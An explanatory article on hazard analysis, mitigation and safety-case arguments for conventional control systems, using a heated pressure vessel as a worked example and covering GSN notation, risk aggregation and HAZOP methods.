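# Hazard analysis and mitigation as the basis of safety cases for conventional control systems

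## The basic terms and a worked example

Hazard analysis identifies, before a machine or plant enters service, how it could hurt people or do other serious damage. Mitigation is what the designers then do about each of these dangers. Railways, aviation, chemical works, nuclear power and the armed forces all rely on both, and the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) puts them at the centre of current practice. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Someone other than the maker must be able to check the evidence and reasoning behind each claim.

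A conventional control system uses sensors, hand-written software or logic, and actuators (such as valves, motors and switches) to control a physical process. None of its behaviour is learned from data. Examples include household thermostats and the flight control systems of most airliners.

### A heated pressure vessel

A small plant can illustrate the terms. It has a closed steel vessel, partly filled with liquid, with an electric heater in its base. Heating raises the pressure, and the process needs a steady 8 bar. A programmable controller reads a pressure sensor, compares the reading with the target and turns the heater up or down. The maker designed the vessel for pressures up to 12 bar.

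If the controller lets the pressure climb, two other devices can still act. The first is a trip, with its own sensor, its own logic and its own switch in the heater's power supply. At 10 bar it opens the switch and the heat goes off, whatever the controller is commanding at the time. The second is a relief valve on top of the vessel. At 11 bar the pressure lifts the valve against a spring, and vapour escapes through a pipe to a place where it can do no harm. The valve needs neither electricity nor software. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) in fact uses a relief valve as its example of a safety system built on "other technology". (IEC is the International Electrotechnical Commission, and engineers know the standard by its number, IEC 61508.)

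All these pressures are illustrative, as is every failure rate attached to the plant later on. Nobody measured them on a real vessel.

The textbook chapter *What is System Safety?* describes a similar tank in which a computer opens one vent and a human operator opens the other. Both depend on the same pressure sensor, so a sensor that reads too low disables both. Giving the trip its own sensor removes this weakness but not every shared one, since the same technician may calibrate both sensors with the same faulty gauge.

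### Losses and hazards

A loss is the outcome that everyone is trying to avoid. For the vessel, it is a rupture that kills someone nearby. Definitions differ on what else counts. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in a handbook on a hazard-analysis method called STPA, include any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a failed mission or a damaged reputation. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, uses the term mishap, which covers unintended death, injury, illness, and damage to property or the environment. IEC's 1997 text used a narrower term, harm, which meant injury to people or damage to their health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. If the vessel burst at night in an empty building and wrecked the plant, that would be a loss under the first two definitions, but not under the third unless someone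 was hurt or their health suffered as a result.

The disagreement over "hazard" matters more, because the rest of a safety case builds on the list of hazards. IEC defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm". On the natural reading, the hot pressurised fluid is the hazard. It is present whenever the plant runs normally at 8 bar, and it goes away only when someone drains the vessel. IEC uses separate terms for what can follow. In a hazardous situation, a person is exposed to the hazard, and in a hazardous event, that exposure ends in harm.

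The Department of Defense defines a hazard more loosely, as "a real or potential condition" that could lead to a mishap. Excess pressure fits this definition, but arguably so does a stuck relief valve or a missing guard rail. Its standard has a separate term, causal factor, for the mechanisms that trigger a hazard, but the analyst has to decide whether a given condition is a hazard or a causal factor.

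Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a state of the whole system that, combined with the worst conditions in its surroundings, will lead to a loss. Pressure above the design limit is a hazard, while a stuck relief valve is only a possible cause of one. They warn analysts against listing "brake failure" or "hydraulic leak" as hazards, because naming a component so early makes less obvious causes easy to overlook. The boundary between the system and its surroundings depends on what designers can control. In their example, the engineers of a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material but not the wind. Similarly, the designers of the vessel can control its pressure but have much less control over who walks past.

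Not all practitioners distinguish as sharply between hazards and component faults. *What is System Safety?* lists lost and corrupted messages among the hazards of a car's internal communications network, whereas Leveson and Thomas would presumably call them causes. The classification depends largely on where the analyst draws the system boundary, and for the firm that supplies the network, the system is the network itself.

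The glossary chapter *Definitions and Terminology* objects that the worst-case definition, taken literally, makes a routine airline flight a hazard, since any aircraft in the air could meet a violent storm. By the same logic, the vessel is a hazard at 8 bar because a lorry might hit it. Leveson and Thomas answer this by adding the condition that a hazard must be a state the designers never want the system to enter. This excludes routine flight, because an aircraft has to fly to do its job. The condition works, but by stipulation, and somebody still has to judge which states the job requires. The glossary's own definition, a phenomenon that "substantially raises risk", requires an equally large judgement about what counts as "substantially".

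The third sense is the most useful for a control system because it identifies something that a sensor can measure and a device can prevent. In this sense, a hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under some foreseeable conditions in its surroundings. The vessel's hazard is pressure above 12 bar. That figure is partly a convention, since sound steel does not fail as soon as the pressure exceeds 12 bar. Analysts likewise have some choice about the temperature at which a chemical reactor counts as dangerous.

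The definition also doesn't cover a vessel whose wall has weakened. Leveson and Thomas describe a tank in which moisture causes corrosion, the corrosion weakens the metal, and the tank then ruptures at its operating pressure. A vessel in that condition could burst at 8 bar even with the controller, the trip and the relief valve all working correctly. The worked example assumes a sound wall, but a real analysis would have to list a weakened wall as a separate hazard.

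These definitions change. IEC (2010) replaced the first edition of its standard with a second, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third.

### Risk, requirements and safe states

Risk depends on how bad a loss would be and how likely it is. Both the IEC and the Department of Defense define it as a "combination" of the two, without specifying how to combine them. *Definitions and Terminology* defines risk more strictly, as the expected value of the harm, and traces this definition to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham de Moivre. If accident type *i* has probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and severity *s<sub>i</sub>*, the risk is the sum of *p<sub>i</sub>* × *s<sub>i</sub>* over all accident types.

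The choice of definition affects how risks compare. A plant with a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing one person has the same expected toll, 0.01 deaths a year, as a plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing a thousand, yet few regulators would treat the two alike. A definition that keeps severity and likelihood separate preserves the difference. The glossary chapter partly concedes this, noting that averages can mislead where extreme events dominate and that analysts need not convert deaths, money and ruined wetland into a single unit.

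Standards define "safety" differently. The IEC defines it as freedom from unacceptable risk. The Department of Defense defines it as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, which no working pressure vessel could satisfy. However, the department's definition of system safety, the engineering discipline, requires only acceptable risk, and engineers work to that weaker standard in practice.

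A mitigation, in the Department of Defense's broad usage, is any measure that removes a hazard, makes it less likely or limits the harm it does. Other writers, including the IEC, often use "mitigate" only for limiting the consequences and "prevent" for the rest. In the broad sense, the trip, the relief valve and a wall between the vessel and the nearest walkway are all mitigations.

A safety requirement states what the system must do, or must never do, to keep a hazard under control. Leveson and Thomas call this a constraint and derive the first kind by negating the hazard, so "pressure exceeds 12 bar" becomes "pressure must not exceed 12 bar". The second kind covers cases where prevention has failed: if the pressure does exceed 12 bar, something must detect this and lower the pressure before the vessel ruptures. They advise leaving solutions, such as a relief valve, out of the constraints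 at this stage, because choosing one early can hide a better one. The IEC instead divides requirements into what a protection must do, such as "cut the heat at 10 bar", and how dependably it must do it, which is stated as a number or a grade.

A safe state is a condition in which the hazard cannot cause a loss. The vessel is in a safe state when its heater is off and its pressure is low. Reaching that state can take time, because a hot vessel stays hot for a while after the current stops, and IEC allows for intermediate safe states along the way. IEC also covers the harder case of equipment that stays safe only while something keeps controlling it. For example, switching off an aircraft at cruising height would not make it safe.

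### Safety is not reliability

Reliability is the proportion of the time for which a system does its job. People often confuse reliability and safety, but a system can have either one without the other.

A factory conveyor can be designed so that its motor runs only while a small electric current holds a switch closed. A loose wire, a dead power supply or a broken sensor will interrupt the current and stop the belt. If this happened every week, the conveyor would be unreliable, but it would hurt nobody, because each failure would put it in a safe state. Engineers call such a design fail-safe. The approach works only if stopping is harmless and the designers know all the ways in which the equipment can fail. IEC's 1997 text left the concept out of the standard because it suits simple equipment with well-understood failures, and the standard had to cover complex equipment too.

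Leveson and Thomas describe the opposite case, a fatal airliner crash in which no component had broken and the software worked as designed. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft after touchdown. Deploying them in the air is dangerous, so software keeps them locked until sensors indicate that the wheels are carrying weight. In Moscow in 2012, a Tupolev landed so softly, and in such a strong crosswind, that the sensors did not activate and the reversers stayed locked. The pilots, who expected the reversers to deploy as usual, called for high engine power, and the engines drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

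*What is System Safety?* illustrates the same distinction with two cars. A car with faulty fuel injection produces less power than it should, which is a failure but generally not dangerous. A car in perfect condition that is travelling too fast for the weather is a hazard, even though nothing has failed. Safety therefore needs its own analysis, because an engineer who studies only reliability has no reason to look at accidents that happen while everything is working.

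Reliability and safety are different properties of the vessel's control system. A trip that cuts the heat twice a week for no reason disrupts production but endangers nobody. If someone types in 13 bar as the target pressure, a controller that holds it perfectly is reliable but drives the plant into its hazard. Only the trip and the relief valve then protect the vessel, so their reliability does matter to safety. Engineers call the chance that a protection will not act when needed its probability of failure on demand.

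### Random and systematic failures

A failure, in IEC's definition, is the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. Failures come from two quite different sources.

Random hardware failures come from wear and physical chance. For example, the relief valve's spring may corrode, or the contacts in the trip's switch may weld together. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will stick, but a large number of similar valves will fail at a fairly steady rate, which engineers can estimate with reasonable accuracy.

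Systematic failures come from mistakes, such as writing the trip's threshold as 100 bar instead of 10, or assuming the wrong unit for a sensor's readings. The ILO Encyclopaedia also lists less obvious triggers, including a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition that the designers did not foresee, and a badly designed operator interface. A systematic failure recurs whenever its conditions recur. Installing a new circuit board with the same program does not fix it, because only a change to the design, the procedure or the documentation removes the cause.

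Software does not wear out, so its failures are all systematic. *Random Failure*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, describes bugs as faults that were there all along and that cause a failure when the input data activate them. The failures can seem to occur at random times, but the randomness comes from the inputs. IEC's 1997 text accordingly holds that statistics cannot accurately quantify systematic failures. Leveson and Thomas reject failure probabilities for software altogether, arguing that software does not behave randomly in the way such probabilities require.

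The difference determines which mitigations work. A second, identical trip protects well against a welded contact, because two contacts seldom weld at the same moment, but it does not protect against a wrong threshold, which both trips would share. The standard illustration is the maiden flight of the Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. The rocket carried two identical units for measuring its position and motion, one of them running as a spare. Both ran the same software, and one software error shut them both down. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) records that the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence.

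The Moscow landing is hard to classify. IEC includes mistakes in the safety requirements among the causes of systematic failure, so by its definition the aircraft arguably failed. It was required to stop on the runway, but the rule for unlocking the reversers did not allow for such a soft landing. Leveson and Thomas treat the same event as an accident in which no component failed. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first compares the aircraft with what its users needed and the second compares each part with its specification. An analyst who looks only for parts that break will miss this accident.

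## The safety argument, premise by premise

### Why regulators began to ask for safety cases

Britain introduced safety cases industry by industry, often after an accident. In 1957 a plutonium-producing reactor at Windscale, in north-west England, caught fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation* traces the country's first Nuclear Installations Act, and its nuclear inspectorate, to that fire. Since a 1965 act, every nuclear plant has needed a licence to operate. According to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002), one standard licence condition requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case.

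Chemical works came next. At Flixborough in 1974, several tonnes of cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, escaped after a badly executed modification, and the explosion killed 28 workers. Two years later a committee of experts proposed that operators identify their major hazards, prevent and control them, and limit the effects of any accident that still occurred. A release of dioxin at Seveso, in Italy, led to a European directive with similar requirements, and from 1984 British regulations required manufacturers to write safety reports on their plants.

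On 6 July 1988 a fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulations should oblige the operator to submit a safety case for each installation. The new rules took effect on 31 May 1993, according to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces them. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992), written by the head of HSE's offshore division, explains how they went further than the 1984 regulations. Those regulations only required a chemical manufacturer to supply certain information. An offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate, and the regulator had to accept the demonstration.

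Accidents are only part of the explanation. A planned review of workplace safety in the early 1970s, under Lord Robens, had already found fault with detailed rules. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) summarises its two complaints: people complied without thinking, and the rules were often out of date when they took effect or soon after. A safety case leaves the choice of precautions to the operator, who then has to justify it. Detailed rules did have some successes. Wilkinson says many people credited Britain's 1965 regulations on power presses with a dramatic fall in accidents, although he doubts that the regulations would have worked as well without active inspectors.

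### The six premises

An offshore safety case, in Barrell's summary, has to demonstrate three things. The operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has evaluated the risks, and has taken or will take measures to reduce them as far as is reasonably practicable. This leaves several steps unstated. For a control system, the full argument has six premises:

1. The analysts have found the system's hazards.
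2. They have found the causes of each hazard.
3. Each hazard has a risk target, and the target has a justification.
4. The mitigations, as designed, bring the risk from each hazard down to its target.
5. The system as built satisfies the safety requirements.
6. The system operates in the conditions that the analysis covered.

The conclusion is that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The list of premises is a reconstruction, and different industries divide the argument differently.

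The other premises depend on the first, because analysts identify causes, set targets and choose mitigations only for the hazards they have listed. If they overlook corrosion of the heated vessel's wall, flawless work on excess pressure will not make up for it.

Each of premises 4, 5 and 6 can fail while the other two hold, though they are easy to confuse. A design with a trip at 10 bar and a relief valve at 11 bar may be adequate, but the vessel in the plant room is not adequate if a programmer enters the trip's threshold as 100 bar. Even if the design and construction are both sound, a new owner could start heating a different liquid that leaves a sticky residue in the relief valve.

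Wilkinson reports that regulators have found that conditions on an installation often differ from those in its safety case. The site can be worse than its case or better, since some well-managed sites submit poor cases. The sixth premise can also have legal force. Wilkinson explains that once the regulator has accepted the case, it is an offence to operate the plant in any other way.

### Writing the argument down

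In the 1950s the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described the parts of an everyday argument. The claim is the conclusion, and the data are the facts that support it. The warrant is the reason those data bear on the claim, and the backing supports the warrant. The qualifier states how strongly the claim holds, and the rebuttal states the exceptions. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces all notations for safety arguments back to this model.

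Suppose the vessel's maker claims that the trip will cut the heat at 10 bar. The data are fifty workshop tests in which the trip did so. The warrant is that a trip that passes these tests will behave the same way on the plant, and the backing might be service records from similar trips. The qualifier is "almost certainly". One rebuttal is that the technician may have used the same faulty gauge to calibrate the trip's sensor and to judge the tests, in which case the trip acted at the wrong pressure all fifty times.

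Real safety cases have often left readers to work out much of the argument for themselves. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, in *Safety Case Development*, studied industrial cases and invariably had to annotate and cross-reference them to extract the argument, which was often convincing. They also noticed that a case tended to depend on a few key people, because only they knew the assumptions behind design decisions, which the document did not record.

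Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which the University of York first developed in the early 1990s, addresses this by drawing the argument as a diagram. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from the British Safety-Critical Systems Club, defines its symbols. A rectangle contains a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim, and a circle contains a reference to a piece of evidence. A parallelogram contains a strategy, a short explanation of how the lower claims support the higher one. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds, the assumptions it depends on and the justification for including it. Arrows connect the symbols and may not form a loop, so no claim can support itself. The standard warns that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true.

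Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) is the main alternative to GSN. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes a version in which an argument is a rule that connects what people know or assume to the claim, much like Toulmin's warrant. A side claim states what else must hold for the rule to apply. GSN authors can leave out a strategy when they think the step is obvious, but CAE treats the rule as one of its basic parts, so authors are more likely to write it down.

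Neither notation tells an author where to begin. Timothy Kelly supplied a method in his 1999 doctoral thesis, and it has six steps:

1. State the claim.
2. Define its terms and its context.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. State what the strategy takes for granted.
5. Carry out the strategy, which produces smaller claims, and return to step 1 for each of them.
6. When a claim is simple enough for evidence to support directly, cite the evidence.

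SCSC illustrates the method with an imaginary factory press. The claim that the press is acceptably safe divides into one claim for each hazard, such as the operator's hands being caught by the plunger, and separate claims about compliance with regulations. One branch ends in an inspection report that supports a claim about the protection around the drive machinery.

The same method gives a list for the heated vessel, the start of which is shown below. The hazard log it mentions is the running record of known hazards.

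- **C1.** The vessel is acceptably safe for heating its specified liquid at 8 bar in its present building.
  - *Context:* the design drawings, the operating manual and the hazard log.
  - *Strategy:* deal with each hazard in the log.
  - **C1.1.** The hazard log is complete.
  - **C1.2.** The risk from pressure above 12 bar meets its target.
    - **C1.2.1.** The analysis covers every credible cause of excess pressure.
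    - **C1.2.2.** The target is justified.
    - **C1.2.3.** A trip at 10 bar and a relief valve at 11 bar, if they meet their specifications, bring the risk down to the target.
    - **C1.2.4.** The installed trip and valve meet their specifications. *Evidence:* test reports.
    - **C1.2.5.** The operator heats only the specified liquid, and tests the trip and valve every year. *Evidence:* plant records.
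  - **C1.3.** The risk from a weakened wall meets its target. *(Not yet developed.)*
  - **C1.4.** The risk from vapour leaving the relief pipe meets its target. *(Not yet developed.)*

Premise 1 appears once, as C1.1, while the other five recur under every hazard. Authors do not always treat C1.1 as a claim that needs support. In one of its introductory examples, SCSC attaches "All credible hazards have been identified" to the strategy as an assumption, which in GSN means a statement deliberately left unsubstantiated. The example only shows how to use the symbol, but a real case that did the same would have no evidence for its most important premise.

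### Risk arguments and confidence arguments

Hawkins observes that most safety cases mix claims about the system with reasons for believing those claims, which makes them long and rambling and causes the reader to lose sight of how the system controls its dangers. For example, "The relief valve lifts at 11 bar" is a claim about the vessel, and "The workshop that tested the valve had an accurate gauge" is a reason for believing it. In 2011, he and three colleagues proposed separating the two kinds of statement, and his 2025 paper builds the separation into a step-by-step method.

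In this method, the risk argument contains only claims about the system, and each claim must concern something with a direct role in the causal chain leading to a hazard. Confidence arguments contain the reasons for trusting particular parts of the risk argument, such as the competence of the staff or the quality of a test. A label on the diagram shows which part each confidence argument supports. Claims about how people use and maintain the system go into the operational arguments.

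Hawkins demonstrates the method on a pump that gives patients insulin. The hazard log lists blood sugar that is too low, blood sugar that is too high, and infection. Before developing these three claims further, the author of the case has to look for reasons why the argument so far might be wrong. Hawkins lists five for the pump, and they lead to different kinds of response:

- The design document may not match the pump that the factory makes. A confidence argument about how engineers wrote and checked the document deals with this.
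- Someone might modify the pump. The developers reply that tests have shown it to be tamper-proof.
- Users may ignore the instructions. An operational argument has to cover training and audits, and part of its evidence will exist only once the pumps are in use.
- The hazard log may be incomplete. This calls for a confidence argument about how the analysts searched, together with a system for reporting new hazards.
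- Experience with earlier pumps has shown that some patients are allergic to the materials. The log therefore gains a fourth hazard, and the risk argument a fourth claim.

The last item changed the list of hazards, which a review of the paperwork for the first three hazards might never have done. However, the example is simplified, and Hawkins constructed it himself. He leaves tests on more complex systems, and tests by independent developers, to future work.

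The separation puts premises 4 and 5 in the risk argument and premise 6 in an operational one. Premises 1 and 2 describe how well the analysts did their work, so under Hawkins's rules they belong in a confidence argument. Hawkins is not quite consistent on this point, because he describes the risk argument as showing that all the hazards have been identified, but the pump example leaves the completeness of the hazard log to a confidence argument. Completeness needs its own evidence in either argument, because the rest of the risk argument depends on the log.

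*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) disputes the need for a separate confidence argument. It holds that confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in each premise and in the justification for the step from premises to conclusion, so a separate argument is unnecessary if all of these are properly supported. The disagreement is largely about layout, since both sides would want evidence that the gauge was accurate. Hawkins's layout has a practical advantage when a case runs to hundreds of pages, because an assessor can read the risk argument first and then decide which parts to question.

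### Does the conclusion follow?

An author who links a claim to a set of lower claims in GSN asserts that the lower claims are together enough to establish it. If the argument deals with hazards one at a time, that assertion can be false even when all six premises are true.

Consider a plant with 200 hazards, each of which has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a fatal accident. A regulator might accept any one of them. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the yearly chance of a fatal accident from hazard *i*, the chance of at least one fatal accident in a year is at most the sum of all the *p<sub>i</sub>*:

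200 × 1/1,000,000 = 2/10,000

If the hazards are independent, the true figure is only slightly lower. With a hundred such plants in the country, a fatal accident would occur about once every fifty years. Approving each hazard individually does not settle whether that rate is tolerable.

The result also depends on how finely the analysts divide the hazards. A single hazard with a risk of four in a million fails a target of one in a million. If the analysts split it into five equal parts, each part passes, although the machine has not changed. Such splits can arise naturally. The list for the imaginary press, for example, has separate entries for hands in the plunger, hands in the drive machinery and the upper body in the drive machinery.

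The definition of "adequately safe" can hide the problem. In the pump example, it means that each hazard's risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Roughly, this allows the maker to stop reducing a risk when further reduction would cost far too much for what it achieves. The conclusion then follows from the claims about individual hazards, but it no longer limits the total risk to the patient.

The usual reply is a total-risk budget. The designers set an acceptable total risk for the whole plant and divide it among the hazards. With a total of 1 in 100,000 a year and equal shares, each of the 200 hazards gets a target of 1 in 20 million, which is twenty times stricter than the original target. Designers can give larger shares to hazards that are expensive to reduce. They can also hold back some of the budget for hazards they have missed, though the size of this reserve is a guess.

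If each hazard stays within its share of a risk budget, the total risk stays within the budget even if the hazards are not independent, because the total cannot exceed the sum of the individual risks. But each risk figure has to describe the complete system, with all the mitigations installed and working together. An analyst who studies one hazard at a time may not have such a figure.

A mitigation for one hazard can create or worsen another. The vessel's relief valve prevents a rupture by releasing hot vapour, which is why C1.4 is on the list. If someone later builds a walkway past the end of the pipe, the vapour could scald a passer-by. In the Moscow landing, the lock meant to stop the thrust reversers deploying in flight also stopped them deploying on the runway. Wilkinson describes an oil platform whose owners had added a pipeline from another field. While preparing the safety case, they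 realised that long stretches of the pressure-relief pipework had no emergency shutdown valves, so a break there would have had major consequences. The modifications cost about £6 million.

Engineers respond by analysing interactions: once they have chosen the mitigations, they add them to the system description and search for hazards again. Barrell presents analysing interactions as a basic purpose of the offshore regime, which was meant to stop operators from examining hardware or activities in isolation. Sometimes the search finds a conflict. Wilson and colleagues treat shutting a plant down for safety and keeping it running as competing goals, and say the safety case needs an explicit strategy for trading one against the other.

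Analysts cannot check every interaction between mitigations. Two hundred mitigations form 19,900 pairs and many more groups of three, so analysts concentrate on mitigations that share a space, a power supply, an operator or a physical effect. Their claim to have found the important interactions is therefore open to the same doubt as their claim to have found the important hazards.

### Which steps are deductive

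A deductive argument makes its conclusion certain if its premises are true, while an inductive argument makes it only probable or credible. Safety cases usually contain both, as *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes, and Hawkins considers them mostly inductive.

The conclusion follows deductively from the six premises only if "acceptably safe" means that the total risk is below a stated figure. The case must also claim that the targets add up to no more than that figure, and that each hazard's risk estimate allows for the effects of the other mitigations. If the list of hazards is complete, the conclusion then follows from adding up the risks.

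*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter form of CAE, recommends making every step from claims to a higher claim deductive. An early draft may contain inductive steps, and a software tool could track them by attaching a side claim reading "something missing here", which stays without evidence until the author works out what is missing. Making a step deductive moves the doubt into a premise, where a reviewer can see and challenge it.

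The premises themselves still rest largely on induction, and one of them rests partly on a value judgement:

| Premise | What logic or arithmetic can settle | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hazards found | Very little | Whether the search missed anything important |
| 2. Causes found | Which combinations of faults lead to the hazard in a given model of the plant | Whether the model includes every cause that matters |
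| 3. Targets justified | Whether the targets fit within the total | Whether the total is acceptable, which is a value judgement |
| 4. Mitigations sufficient | The remaining risk, given the failure rates and any assumption of independence | Whether those rates and assumptions are correct |
| 5. System built as required | Whether a program matches a precise specification, if someone can prove it | Whether tests and inspections are a good guide to everything else |
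| 6. Operation as analysed | Very little | Whether people will go on using the plant in the same way |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* describes a standard under which every deductive step must be valid and every inductive step must reach a set threshold of probability or credibility. On its own, a threshold for each step has the same weakness as a target for each hazard. If each of the six premises is 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is about 26% if they are independent, and could be as high as 30% if they are not.

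Such percentages are hard to justify. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposed techniques for calculating confidence in assurance arguments, which include safety arguments. Most proposals came with a worked example that gave a plausible answer, but only two had any empirical assessment. Graydon and Holloway then varied the examples where they could, and found an implausible result for nine of the twelve techniques. They acknowledge that one such result does not prove a technique useless, since the technique might still do better on average than unaided judgement. Showing that would take controlled experiments or historical studies, and they advise against relying on any of the techniques to approve a critical system until they have been validated further.

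## Finding the hazards

Premise 1 is that the analysts have found the system's hazards. They can start their search from past accidents, the system's purpose, the places where people will use it, or a drawing of its parts. Most projects combine a few of these approaches because each draws on different knowledge.

### Accident records, functions and driving situations

The easiest way to find hazards is to draw on past experience. Companies and research institutes keep checklists of what has gone wrong at similar plants, and an analyst marks whatever could happen at the new one. *Risk analysis of a distillation unit* (Taylor, Hansen and colleagues, 1982) describes a checklist based on some 2,000 accident reports. It is arranged as a tree, so a team can skip a whole branch that is irrelevant to their plant. Three people worked through it in about 20 minutes and found one hazard that two much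 longer analyses had missed. But any such checklist covers only the kinds of accident its compilers knew about.

Preliminary hazard analysis takes place at the concept stage, before detailed drawings exist. The analysts work from a description of what the system will do and where, along with checklists and the hazard lists of similar systems. They write down every hazard they can think of, with a first estimate of its seriousness, and this list becomes the first version of the hazard log. For the heated vessel, "an electrically heated tank of liquid at 8 bar, in a building where people work" is enough to suggest rupture, scalding and electric shock. Changes are cheap at this stage. For example, moving the vessel to an empty room costs almost nothing while the building is still a sketch.

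In civil aviation, analysts start by listing the aircraft's functions, such as slowing down on the runway. ARP4761A, guidelines issued by the engineering society SAE International in December 2023, calls the method functional hazard assessment. For each function, analysts ask what would happen if it were lost, worked incorrectly, or operated when it wasn't wanted. They repeat the questions for each phase of flight, because the answers differ. Losing reverse thrust matters little in the cruise but may matter a great deal on a short, wet runway. Reverse thrust in flight can bring the aircraft down. Analysts do this first for the whole aircraft and then for each system. They also look separately for dangers that aren't tied to a single function, such as a bird strike or a burst fluid line.

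Hazard analysis for cars needs another step, because the same fault can be harmless or fatal depending on the situation. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles, analysts therefore combine each malfunction with the situations in which it might occur. A parking brake that applies itself has no effect on a parked car but could make a car spin on a wet motorway. Analysts call each harmful combination a hazardous event and grade it to decide how strict the requirements must be.

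Combining ten malfunctions with five types of road, four kinds of weather and six manoeuvres gives 1,200 cases. Teams merge similar cases to reduce the number, but careless merging can hide an important one. The standard covers only malfunctions. A different standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise while the equipment works as intended.

### A HAZOP of the heated vessel

Chemical plants rely mainly on the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. It came out of the British company ICI in the early 1960s, when three people spent three days a week for four months going through the design of a new phenol plant. They began by looking for alternatives to each part of the design and ended up looking for deviations from it. A modern study proceeds as follows:

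1. The company assembles a team of about five or more. It includes a leader who did not work on the design, a recorder, a design engineer, an operator and someone who will maintain the plant.
2. The team divides the drawings into sections, called nodes, each with a clear intended behaviour. The heated vessel has two: the vessel with its heater, and the relief pipe.
3. For each node, the leader picks a parameter, such as pressure, flow, temperature, level or time.
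4. The leader combines it with a guide word: *no*, *more*, *less*, *reverse*, *as well as*, *part of* or *other than*. For anything that happens in sequence, *early* and *late* are useful too. If the combination makes sense, it is a deviation.
5. The team suggests causes of the deviation, works out the consequences and lists the safeguards that already exist.
6. If the safeguards look inadequate, or nobody knows, the recorder writes down an action and the name of the person responsible for it.
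7. The team moves on to the next combination, until it has covered every node.

Part of the record for the vessel might look like this:

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguards | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More pressure in the vessel | The controller's sensor reads low, so the heater stays on | Pressure passes 12 bar and the vessel may rupture | Trip at 10 bar; relief valve at 11 bar | Check whether the same gauge calibrates both sensors |
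| Late heating cut-off | The trip's switch opens slowly, and the heater stays hot afterwards | Pressure keeps rising past 10 bar | Relief valve | Measure how far the pressure rises after the cut-off |
| Less liquid in the vessel | The relief valve leaks slightly for months | The heater stands in vapour and overheats the base, while the pressure stays at 8 bar | None | Add a switch that cuts the heat at low level |
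| No flow in the relief pipe | Someone leaves a cap on the pipe after maintenance | The valve lifts but the vapour cannot escape | Trip | Add the pipe's outlet to the yearly test |
| Reverse flow in the relief pipe | The valve sticks open after lifting, and the vessel then cools | Air enters and mixes with the vapour | None | Find out whether the mixture could ignite |

The row on low liquid level is the most useful. The controller, the trip and the relief valve all respond to pressure, so none of them would react while the heater damaged the steel beneath it. The last row ends in a question, which is common. A HAZOP meeting is not well suited to working out the chemistry of an air-vapour mixture, so the team assigns the question to one person and moves on to the next item.

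A study of a medium-sized chemical plant, with about 1,200 pieces of equipment and piping, takes around 40 meetings. The same accident comes up repeatedly, since high pressure in one vessel is a consequence in one row and a cause in the next. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues say in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that this repetition gives the team a second chance to notice something, but also bores people, who then propose fewer ideas. Primatech, a consultancy, warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set will probably miss important ones.

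Printed prompts may help a tired team. Taylor and colleagues ran HAZOPs on two related designs, and for the second they gave the team forms that listed common causes. They recorded 9 possible disturbances in the equipment the designs shared the first time and 19 the second. The forms may not account for the whole increase, because the second study also benefited from the experience of the first.

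### How much the search misses

No method proves that its list of hazards is complete. A HAZOP record can show that the team applied every guide word to every node, but not that the team thought of every cause or that the drawings included everything that matters. *Process hazard analysis, hazard identification and scenario definition* (Cameron, Mannan and colleagues, 2017) calls hazard identification the weakest link in risk assessment and says that existing methods, including HAZOP, do not guarantee completeness. Suokas had separate analysts study the same object in parallel for his 1985 dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, and concluded that a HAZOP search is closer to a rule of thumb than to an algorithm.

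Nobody knows the full number of hazards in a system, so researchers can't measure how many a search missed. They have instead compared the results of different methods or teams, or compared a list of hazards with later accidents.

The distillation study compared methods on a plant much like the heated vessel. Grindsted Products, a Danish firm, was building a steam-heated kettle, run by a programmable controller, to separate methanol from a chemical product. The HAZOP team examined seven sections of the plant and made 12 changes to the design. The analysts then considered what would happen if an operator did each of the 15 steps in the operating procedure too early, too late, on the wrong object or not at all. This "action error analysis" led to 23 more changes.

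In all, the project found about 200 significant sources of hazard that were visible on the drawings. Taylor and colleagues estimate that the HAZOP found about 35% of them. Adding the action error analysis raised the figure to 99%, and the accident checklist and the safety officer's final inspection found the rest. The project found about twenty more sources only while engineers were preparing the finished plant for use, because the drawings did not show them. One was a set of drain taps that would have sent a jet of hot water against a neighbouring pipe and onto the operator.

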